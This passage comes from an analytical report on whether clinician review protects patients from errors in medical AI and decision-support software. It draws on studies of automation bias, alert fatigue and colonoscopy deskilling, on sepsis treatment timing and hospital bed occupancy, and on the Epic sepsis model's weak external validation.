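*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, found a measurable benefit from a prompt at the moment of decision. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. However, the design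 may have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the other three models had no particular reason to make them too. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may well make the same one, and the light could be green.

Experience gives some protection. It roughly doubled the share of correct readings in the mammography experiment, and it had a larger effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in the brain. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% when they worked alone. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.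 There were only 30 readings per group. The two experiments suggest that experience helps, at least in image reading, although Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) hold that experts are no better protected than amateurs because complacency is partly "learned carelessness". Even if experience does help, a hospital can't put its most experienced radiologist on every shift.

Clinicians are poor judges of whether AI has misled them. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised study in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI were associated with its misleading effect, yet the clinicians denied being misled. Seeing the results of treatment may not be enough to correct them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The physicians could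 have learned from feedback that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so.

### Ignoring right advice

The best evidence on ignored advice comes from simple medication alerts, which hospitals have used for decades. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts and found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. If the sample was typical, prescribers were right to dismiss about 28 of every 100 alerts and wrong to dismiss about 25.

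Reviewers' agreement with overrides varied widely by type of warning. They agreed with 92% of overrides of allergy warnings, many of which concern old or doubtful entries in the record, but with only 12% of overrides of kidney function warnings. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are bad or that prescribers are not reading them, and a hospital has to look at individual cases to find out which.

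When most alerts are false or unhelpful, clinicians can also start to pay less attention to the good ones, which is called alert fatigue. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) followed 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. If the fall compounds, three extra reminders reduce the likelihood by about two thirds. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance, but the study found no effect of workload by itself. A hospital could therefore regain some attention by removing duplicate reminders, without hiring more staff.

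Doctors also fail to use good advice from language models. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources only, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

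In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in the same people. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The important cases for review are those in which only the physician or only the model was right at first.

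| Physician's judgement of the sources | Model right, physician wrong: physician switched | Model wrong, physician right: physician gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

A physician who switched at random would have the same percentage in both columns, so the gap between 64% and 35% shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. Most of that ability disappeared when a source seemed to support the model. In those cases, physicians accepted 77% of the right answers that could have helped them and 65% of the wrong answers that could hurt them. The sources were informative, because the model was right far more often when physicians found support for its answer. But a citation that seems to support a wrong answer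 removes the doubt that would have protected the patient. The percentages in the second column are rough because they come from only 48 decisions.

### Evidence that review works

In the most encouraging experiment on bad advice, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult written cases and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice. The advice came from a model that had looked better than doctors on past patients overall but did poorly on complex ones.

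Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time. They would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Physicians using the software may therefore have done better than physicians alone, even though the software's recommendations were worse than the physicians' own choices.

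The physicians showed some automation bias. They chose the exact treatment that the model recommended more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), and they were about as likely to do so when the advice was poor as when it was good. But many used poor advice as a starting point and moved one step away from it, for example to a little more fluid or a lower dose. These nearby choices were optimal much more often than choices further away. A few participants wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt that someone was watching and judging the decision. Clinicians can correct advice this way only when there are nearby options to move to, which a radiologist deciding whether a scan shows a bleed does not have.

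Trials with real patients give stronger evidence of benefit but less information about m. Sánchez reports that the Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible polyps on the screen, against 40.4% without it.

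These results are for the doctor and the software together. In the Swedish trial, the AI may have missed some cancers that the radiologists then missed too, while finding enough others to make up for them. Review may therefore catch few of the AI's errors even in a programme that works better overall.

A pathology trial comes closer to measuring the buffer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, 12 of which met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Those 12 are a tenth of the wrong predictions, a much smaller share than in the mammography experiment, but they exclude mistakes the pathologists would have made without the AI.

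Sánchez offers a plausible reason why AI seems to help more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked polyp by looking at that spot. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a busy doctor may accept or reject it on first impressions. No trial has tested this idea directly.

Few trials show a clinician and software together clearly outperforming both the clinician alone and the software alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but the combination did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues report similar results in dermatology. The model correctly answered 168 of the 192 questions that three physicians rated (87.5%), while physicians who had its help were right 82.6% of the time across the whole study.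 The physicians rejected some of the model's errors but also many of its correct answers. The product e × m × r omits the harm from rejecting correct answers because it counts only harm that starts with the tool. Clinician review can therefore loosen the coupling and still increase the total number of errors that reach patients.

### Keeping the first judgement independent

If advice distorts a doctor's judgement, one remedy is to have the doctor decide before seeing it. The physicians in the dermatology study did this, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the model disagreed. They might have done worse if they had seen the model's answer first, but the study had no group that did. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. The evidence for having doctors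 decide first is therefore weaker than intuition suggests.

A written first answer also creates a record, which a hospital needs to tell whether a doctor agreed with the software or just accepted its answer. The hospital can then count how often doctors change a right answer to a wrong one, which is most of what it needs to estimate m.

Some designers try to keep clinicians' judgment independent by making the advice less direct. Janhonen and colleagues describe a proposal from research on heart tracings to show several possible diagnoses instead of one, so that the right answer is more likely to be among them and the reader has to choose. Sivaraman and colleagues tested a similar idea for treatment. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time, almost the same as with no advice. They moved towards the listed options whether or not those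 were good, and some disliked receiving conflicting suggestions with similar confidence. Physicians who saw only a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation, and sometimes avoided a good treatment because it was on the list.

Janhonen and colleagues also report another approach, suppressing the AI's output in some cases. Its proponents found that this reduced clinicians' errors. A tool that needs clinician review presumably can't reliably detect its own errors, so suppression probably works best where developers already know the tool is weak, such as on a type of scan that was rare in the training data.

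The order of work also affects how independent the software's advice is. The title *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates that what a doctor tells a model can make its advice more accurate or more harmful. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may only get the same opinion back. To get an independent second opinion, the doctor would have to enter the findings without the conclusion.

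Even a doctor who reaches a decision before seeing the software's output is not fully independent of it if both rely on the same data, such as one mislabelled blood sample. The doctor needs at least one source that the software doesn't have, such as an examination, a conversation with the patient or a fresh sample.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer must also be able to do the task without the tool, and regular use of the tool may erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland. Sánchez reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced polyp-detection software, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. If the software caused the drop, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma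 that the same doctors would have found before.

The patients or the season could account for some of the drop, because the researchers did not randomise anybody. The Hospitalist notes that detection fell in all the centres but by very different amounts. Detection of colorectal cancer itself did not fall, with 6 cases before and 8 after, but these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

The study drew several critical letters. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be reallocating their skill instead of losing it. When software watches for polyps, a doctor can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or misleading.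 They recommended regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited evidence that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on, as if they were looking for the software's markers instead of polyps. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

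A prospective trial from Norway has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also signed the Polish reply. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, it was about the same as at the start.

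The two studies do not directly contradict each other. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with an uncertainty range of 24% lower to 12% higher, so a modest loss remains possible. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easy to overlook and which the software is good at finding. The Norwegian doctors had each done only 69 to 312 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few for habits to change. The Norwegian trial had the better design, and its results make a large, rapid loss of skill look unlikely. Neither study shows what happens to a doctor who works with such software for ten years, or to one who has never worked without it.

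### What an effective reviewer needs

Reviewers need time as well as skill, but researchers have rarely measured how time pressure affects review. Janhonen and colleagues argue that time pressure and workload make complacency worse. This is plausible, but they give no measurements. The experiments with planted errors were calmer than normal hospital work. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still missed errors. The sepsis physicians did better with a median of 106 seconds, so more time doesn't guarantee better review, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

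Review also takes time that hospitals may have hoped the tool would save. Consultations in the Spanish simulation were 10.7% longer with the assistant. In a hypothetical example, a nurse receives 30 alerts in a twelve-hour shift and spends four minutes on each, for a total of two hours. If seven in ten alerts are false, 84 minutes go to false alarms. A manager who relies on the nurse as a buffer has to set aside two hours of the shift for review, or the nurse will check the alerts less carefully.

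Reviewers also need the authority to act on their doubts. None of these experiments tested this, because every participant was free to overrule the software. In a hospital, a nurse may doubt a score but need a doctor to cancel the order that followed from it. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that classifies a patient as fit to go home because it has no information about the stairs up to the patient's bedroom. A physiotherapist who has asked about the stairs has the missing information, but it protects the patient only if the physiotherapist can delay the discharge. They also warn that pressure for productivity can turn decision support into "decision substitution", in which a clinician nominally decides but in practice approves whatever the software recommends.

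The conditions for catching errors vary within a single hospital. A ward nurse has a fair chance of catching a false alarm if they can talk to the patient, repeat a measurement and call a doctor who will listen. A doctor who works through a long queue of scores in another building, with only the same record the software read, will catch few errors beyond the obvious ones.

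## How much time and how many alternatives are there?

A nurse or doctor who recognises a wrong output still has to correct it before the patient comes to harm. How long they have depends mostly on the illness and the treatment, and very little on the software. The same chest X-ray program might check healthy job applicants for old tuberculosis scars and a ventilated patient for a collapsed lung. Even if it were equally accurate at both tasks, staff could have weeks to catch a missed scar but might have less than ten minutes to catch a missed collapsed lung.

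The slack is what remains after staff have done everything a correction requires:

slack = time until harm is hard to reverse − time to notice the error − time to act on it

Suppose software misses a case of sepsis and the patient needs antibiotics within 180 minutes. A nurse notices after 90 minutes that the patient is confused, a doctor arrives 30 minutes later, and the first dose takes another 30. That is 150 minutes in total, which leaves 30 minutes of slack. On a busier night, when each step takes 50% longer, the same software error means the dose is given after 225 minutes, which is 45 minutes late.

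### Time in different uses

Clinical guidelines give a rough idea of how long patients can wait. Under the English guidance *Diabetic eye screening surveillance pathways*, services should issue at least 95% of urgent referrals within two weeks of the examination and 90% of routine ones within three weeks. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the main international sepsis guideline, allows one or three hours before antibiotics, depending on how ill the patient is and how likely sepsis is. The times for cancer and stroke below are rough figures from ordinary practice.

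| Use | Time to correct a wrong output | What ends it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Weeks to months | Permanent loss of sight | *Diabetic eye screening surveillance pathways* |
| Cancer screening | Weeks to months | Surgery after a false alarm, or spread of a missed cancer | Ordinary practice |
| Sepsis | One to three hours, sometimes longer | Organ failure | Prescott and colleagues |
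| Stroke triage | Minutes | Death of brain tissue | Ordinary practice |
| Anaesthesia | Seconds to minutes | Loss of oxygen or circulation | Maxwell and colleagues |

As with sepsis alerts, missed cases are harder to catch than false alarms. If an eye-screening program wrongly clears someone, that person may not see a clinician until the next screening. The German-language guideline *Diagnostics, treatment and monitoring of diabetic eye disease (Update 2026)* recommends a check every year for mild disease, every six months for moderate disease and every three months for severe disease that has not yet produced new blood vessels. If the software misses severe disease and the next appointment is in 12 months, the check comes nine months late. England screens people only every 24 months after two negative results in a row, according to *Diabetic eye screening pathways patient grading referral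 surveillance* (2012). This is sensible if disease rarely advances quickly in such people, but it doubles the wait when the second result was wrong.

In stroke triage, an error uses up the time available to correct it. Clot-dissolving drugs usually have to start within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, and brain tissue dies throughout that period. Suppose software that sorts a radiologist's queue overlooks a bleed and moves four other scans ahead of it. At five minutes a scan, the patient waits 20 minutes longer than without the software. The radiologist then catches the error by reading the scan correctly, but the patient may have lost some speech or movement in those 20 minutes. In the earlier formula, m (the chance that review misses the error) is low and r (the chance that nobody corrects it in time) is high.

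### Delay in sepsis

Sepsis is between these extremes, and researchers have studied the effect of delay closely. In 2013, New York began requiring hospitals to follow protocols for recognising and treating it. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) uses the resulting records of 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals. Staff had to take blood cultures, measure lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and give broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria. Each extra hour they took to complete all three was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. For a typical patient, the risk of death was about 3 percentage points higher if staff finished at six hours instead of within the first hour. If delay was the cause and its effect was even, each hour led to about 6 more deaths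 per 1,000 patients.

These delays weren't random, so patients who waited may have differed in other ways. The researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and severity. They also calculated that a hidden difference could explain the result only if it was at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and raised the odds of death by more than 35%. Slower completion of intravenous fluids had no clear link with mortality, which is mild evidence that slow treatment wasn't just a sign of a bad hospital. If it were, slow fluids should have looked harmful too.

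The average also hides large differences between patients. The link was stronger in people who needed vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit* points out that the effect of each hour was not statistically significant in patients who did not need them.

The study measured time from the start of the protocol, when staff already suspected sepsis. Measuring from arrival gave similar results, but every patient had come in through the emergency department, so the study provides little evidence about people who develop sepsis on a ward. A warning tool is supposed to shorten the period before anyone suspects sepsis, so the timing of the Epic model's alerts matters as well as their accuracy.

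Later studies consistently find that delay is dangerous for the sickest patients, but their findings for other patients conflict. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (Gross, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) examined 34,087 emergency patients with suspected sepsis who were not yet in shock, the stage at which blood pressure falls dangerously. Two models sorted them by how likely they were to have sepsis and to develop shock. At the main site, patients with probable sepsis died less often if they received antibiotics within an hour of triage. Among those with only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, the study found no clear difference between early and late treatment. This group made up 38% of the patients at that site, and 1.9% of them died or went into hospice care, compared with 23.2% of the highest-risk group.

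By contrast, Hsieh, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, found similar patterns in patients with and without shock. They studied 15,317 patients at one Taiwanese hospital over 24 years. Mortality was 35.9% among those treated within an hour and 47.4% among the others, but the others were sicker to begin with. After adjustment, the early group's risk of death at any given time was only about 6% lower. Risk rose more noticeably when treatment was delayed beyond about three hours.

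Randomised trials would better settle whether earlier antibiotics save lives, but Prescott and colleagues found only two, and neither showed that they do. Most patients in the trials were not in shock, and the early and late groups received antibiotics well under three hours apart, so the trials could easily have missed a real effect. The guideline rates the certainty of the evidence on timing as very low, although Prescott told CHEST Physician, in *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship*, that "the faster you can diagnose sepsis and initiate treatment, the better patients do".

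The recommendations are more flexible than that remark implies. Doctors should give antibiotics within an hour if the patient is in shock or probably has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they can spend up to three hours investigating. If infection is unlikely, they can hold off and watch the patient closely. A sepsis score is therefore more loosely coupled for a stable patient with a fever of uncertain cause than for one whose blood pressure is falling, even on the same ward.

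Software that sorts patients this way also affects how much time people have to correct its mistakes. In the lowest-risk group that Gross and colleagues identified at their main site, 1,654 of 11,235 patients turned out to have sepsis and 182 developed shock. The models ran on past records there, so they did not delay anyone's care. But if a hospital used them to decide who could wait, the patients they misjudged would be made to wait despite having the least time to spare.

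Software can also give staff more time. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial in which an automatic flag in the health record and a message to the emergency department's pharmacist cut the average wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacist probably mattered too, because someone still had to prepare the drug.

### The cost of treating too early

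Treating at once may not be the safest response to every alert, because early treatment can cause harm. *Frequency of Antibiotic Overtreatment and Associated Harms* (Shappell, Yu and Klompas, 2025) reviewed the records of 600 adults who received broad-spectrum antibiotics for suspected sepsis in seven emergency departments. In hindsight, 31.5% probably or certainly had no bacterial infection. Within 90 days, 17.3% of all the patients had a complication that the antibiotics might have caused, most often a new infection with resistant bacteria or carriage of them without symptoms. The study had no untreated group for comparison, so some of these complications might have happened anyway.

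The patients without a likely bacterial infection died more often than the others, 9.0% against 4.9%. Their real illnesses may have been more dangerous, but treating for sepsis could also have delayed the right diagnosis. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

Gupta, Millham and colleagues (2026) identified some of those other illnesses in *Likelihood of Bacterial Infection in Immunocompromised Patients Treated With IV Antibiotics*, a review of 350 people treated for possible sepsis at nine hospitals. Bacterial infection was definite or probable in 59.1% of patients with normal immune systems and 49.5% of those with weakened ones. Among the uninfected patients with normal immunity, about a fifth had heart disease or too much fluid in the body. Sepsis treatment can harm these patients. The guideline suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram within three hours when sepsis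 has reduced blood flow to the organs. That is at least 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kilograms, which a failing heart may be unable to handle.

These drawbacks are hard to weigh against 6 deaths per 1,000 for each hour of delay, because that estimate comes from people with confirmed sepsis, and many people who trigger an alert don't have it. For them, spending an hour on an examination and a chest X-ray may be safer.

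### Alternatives and irreversible steps

Time is useful only if staff have alternatives, such as ordering a second test, changing the drug, or waiting and watching. The available alternatives differ from one use of the software to another.

| Use | Second test | Other treatment or waiting | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | A specialist's examination | Repeat photographs every few months | Sight already lost |
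| Cancer screening | More imaging, then a biopsy | Monitoring of some slow-growing cancers | Removal of healthy tissue, or spread of a missed cancer |
| Sepsis | Blood cultures, which take a day or more | A narrower antibiotic, or close watching if infection is unlikely | Organ damage, resistant bacteria |
| Stroke triage | A further scan | Few options once the treatment window closes | Dead brain tissue, or bleeding caused by a clot-dissolving drug |
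| Anaesthesia | A second monitor, or a direct look at the patient | Hand ventilation and drugs that counteract the first | Brain damage from lack of oxygen |

Cancer screening has a long series of checks for false alarms. If software marks a harmless spot on a mammogram, the woman usually has more images and then a biopsy before a surgeon operates. These tests will probably reveal the software's error, though she may spend frightening weeks waiting. If the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, none of these tests takes place.

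There are many tests for sepsis, but none gives a quick, decisive answer. According to the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), clinicians should not use any single test to confirm or exclude it. The guideline panel also found too little evidence to recommend new rapid tests of the body's response to infection. A doctor who doubts a sepsis score within the first hour mostly has to rely on examining the patient, routine blood tests and scans.

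Where doctors lack ready access to laboratory tests or scans, they may not have even the three hours. Prescott and colleagues cite an expert panel's advice to give antibiotics without delay to patients with possible sepsis if doctors cannot readily test for other causes and still suspect infection. The same score is then more tightly coupled in a rural clinic than in a city hospital, because waiting will bring no new information.

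Another drug is often available too. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* reports that only 9.5% of suspected cases treated with broad-spectrum antibiotics had resistant organisms. Many of the other patients could probably have received a narrower drug, but doctors didn't know which ones at the start. Once test results arrive, doctors can change or stop the antibiotic, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine advises them to do so.

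CIDRAP's *Antibiotic de-escalation in sepsis patients is uncommon, US study finds* describes an analysis of 236 American hospitals in which doctors seldom narrowed sepsis patients' antibiotics, although patients whose doctors did had fewer bad outcomes. A reversible treatment is a buffer only if a doctor has time to look at the results and enough confidence to stop a drug that a colleague started.

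Surgery leaves the least room for correction. Some infections need an operation or a drain to remove their source, ideally within six hours of diagnosis. A mistaken operation leaves a wound and a scar, and a delay can kill the patient. A wrong output can therefore do permanent damage whether it leads the surgeon to operate or to wait.

### How a full hospital loses its slack

All these options need a free bed, nurse, scanner or operating room. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how hospitals run out of them. The title is nuclear power slang for a boiler filling completely with water. A boiler normally holds both water and steam, and the steam can expand or shrink when conditions change. Without that cushion, the boiler suddenly behaves differently and becomes hard to control. The staff at Three Mile Island feared the same thing would happen in their plant's pressurizer.

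Spare beds and staff help a hospital absorb delays and surges in patients. Each unit has its own nurses and some room, so if the intensive care unit is full, staff can keep a new patient in the recovery room or the emergency department for a while. But empty beds cost money, so managers use better scheduling and information systems to fill them, which spreads the hospital's fixed costs over more patients. This works well for some time, because a full unit can still send patients to another that has room. Once every unit is full, a small delay in one can stop work in the others.

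Cook and Rasmussen describe a case from a large American hospital. Surgeons were finishing a routine operation on patient A, but the recovery room was full. Patient B was there waiting for an intensive care bed. Patient C occupied that bed but was well enough for an ordinary ward. Patient D was ready to leave the ward but still had the bed C needed, because he was waiting for a relative to drive him home. The relative was late, so patient A could not be moved and the operating room was blocked. Nobody had made a medical error, and no one looking only at patient A could have found the cause.

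The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators paired each operation with an expected discharge, and senior managers began deciding individual bed moves. Cook and Rasmussen also describe a case in which staff anaesthetised a patient, assuming that an intensive care bed would come free. The patient in that bed got worse, so staff had to cancel the operation.

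People in a full hospital also start to protect themselves. A nurse may report that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or a doctor may keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone due for surgery. Each trick helps one unit but keeps the hospital full for longer. Cook and Rasmussen based their argument on cases and a theoretical model, and noted that little research existed. The cases show how a hospital can become tightly coupled, but not how often it happens.

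When a hospital is full, a decision support error can harm patients other than the one it concerned. Suppose a false sepsis alert persuades a cautious doctor to move a patient to intensive care. If there are five empty beds, the mistake leads to a night of unnecessary monitoring. If the patient takes the last bed, someone else's operation may be cancelled, or a patient in the emergency department may wait longer for treatment. A review of the software's errors would probably not include those two people, because the software had nothing to do with them.

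### Occupancy today

American hospitals now have much less spare capacity than when Cook and Rasmussen wrote. Leuchter, Delarmente and colleagues (2025), in *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage*, found that average occupancy rose from 63.9% in 2009–2019 to 75.3% in the year after the COVID-19 emergency ended. About 510,000 beds were in use in both periods, but the number of staffed beds fell 16%, from 802,000 to 674,000. The number of spare beds therefore fell 42%, from 290,000 to 167,000.

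*Systemic solutions to emergency department boarding* emphasises that a bed without a nurse provides no slack. Leuchter and colleagues expect occupancy of adult beds to reach 85% by about 2032 as the population ages, if admission rates and the number of staffed beds stay the same. They estimate that 10% more beds or 10% fewer admissions would prevent this. Occupancy also varies widely by state, from 43% in Wyoming to 88% in Rhode Island.

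A ward with an average occupancy of 75% or 85% can still run out of beds, because demand varies from day to day. In a simple model of a 20-bed ward, patients arrive independently, so the number who need a bed follows a Poisson distribution.

| Average number who need a bed | Average as a share of the beds | Chance that more than 20 need one |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 75% | 8.3% |
| 17 | 85% | 19.5% |

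Average demand rises by less than a third from the first row to the last, but the chance of running out of beds rises nearly eightfold. Real wards can borrow beds from one another, which helps until the others are full too. They also face winter epidemics, which make shortages more likely than in the model because many people fall ill at once.

Experts disagree about the level at which bed occupancy becomes dangerous. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* notes that hospitals commonly aim for less than 85%, while some reports suggest that mortality starts to rise at 92.5%. The right figure may depend on hospital size and ward type. Occupancy is also a crude measure of workload because it does not reflect how ill patients are or how quickly they come and go.

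### Time saved by AI

AI could restore some of this slack if it made staff faster. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, it reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Radiologists could use some of the hours saved to look twice at difficult images or discuss them with a colleague, but there will be no more slack than before if managers fill the time with more scans.

Cook and Rasmussen would expect the second outcome. They quote a "law of stretched systems", according to which "every system always operates at its capacity" and people use each improvement to get more work out of the system. Hospitals have the same financial reason to fill working hours as to fill beds. *Connect Care Project, Bridging the Gap Between Acute and Post-Acute Care* reports that efforts to move patients through hospitals faster already put more pressure on the doctors who look after them.

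A department that fills all the time AI saves can end up less protected than it was before it had the software. Suppose a radiologist's daily scans take eight hours to read without AI and six with it. If the hospital adds scans until the day is eight hours long again, the radiologist reads a third more of them. On a day when the AI is not working, those scans take about 10.7 hours, so more than two and a half hours of reading has to wait or go to someone else, a risk that did not exist before the hospital bought the software.

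More scans may still be worth this risk, because patients who would have waited weeks get an earlier diagnosis. But a hospital cannot count the same hours as both extra capacity and time for checking the software. It could find out how the hours are used by recording how many scans each radiologist reads and how long each scan takes, before and after the software arrives.

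## What did the Epic sepsis model's failure show?

The Epic sepsis model is probably the best-documented case of a widely used decision support tool that performed badly. Hundreds of American hospitals had the first version before any independent team published a test of it. When researchers tested it, it missed most cases of sepsis, and most of its alerts were false. But the studies did not measure whether these errors harmed patients, so the case can support two very different conclusions about loose coupling.

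### The first version

Epic released the model in 2018, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It was a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of statistical model. Each entry from the health record (x) has a fixed weight (b). The software adds up the weighted entries and converts the total (z) into a score between 0 and 100:

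z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … 

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

"Penalised" means that training shrinks the weights that add little, so the model is less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* explains the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. It also describes a surge in the model's alerts early in the pandemic.

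In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey told Siwicki that the company had studied hundreds of possible variables and kept 50. These covered vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders, including those for antibiotics. The software recalculated the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and many hospitals chose 6.

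The medication orders mattered a great deal. Suppose a patient's total is z = −3, which gives a score of 4.7 and no alert. A doctor suspects an infection and orders an antibiotic, which in this invented example adds 0.5 to the total. The score rises to 7.6, and the doctor gets a warning about an infection she is already treating.

### The Michigan test

By 2021, 170 Epic customers were using the company's sepsis model. That year, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the model's first independent validation. It was an external validation, which tests a model on patients from a place or period that did not supply the training data. They examined 38,455 hospital stays and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of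 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to assess about 8 patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

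Even the ratio of 8 to 1 overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already treated most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of the 843 had received their antibiotics late. If an alert is meant to find patients whom doctors would otherwise treat too slowly, staff would have had to assess about 38 people to find each such patient.

The model was also less likely to flag the patients whom doctors treated late, the cases where doctors most needed help. Healthcare Innovation reports that about 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got antibiotics on time. Combining these figures gives roughly 1,685 sepsis patients whom doctors treated promptly and 867 whom they treated late. The model flagged about 39% of the first group and 21% of the second. A good backup would flag a larger share of the second group, because its purpose is to catch what the first safeguard misses.

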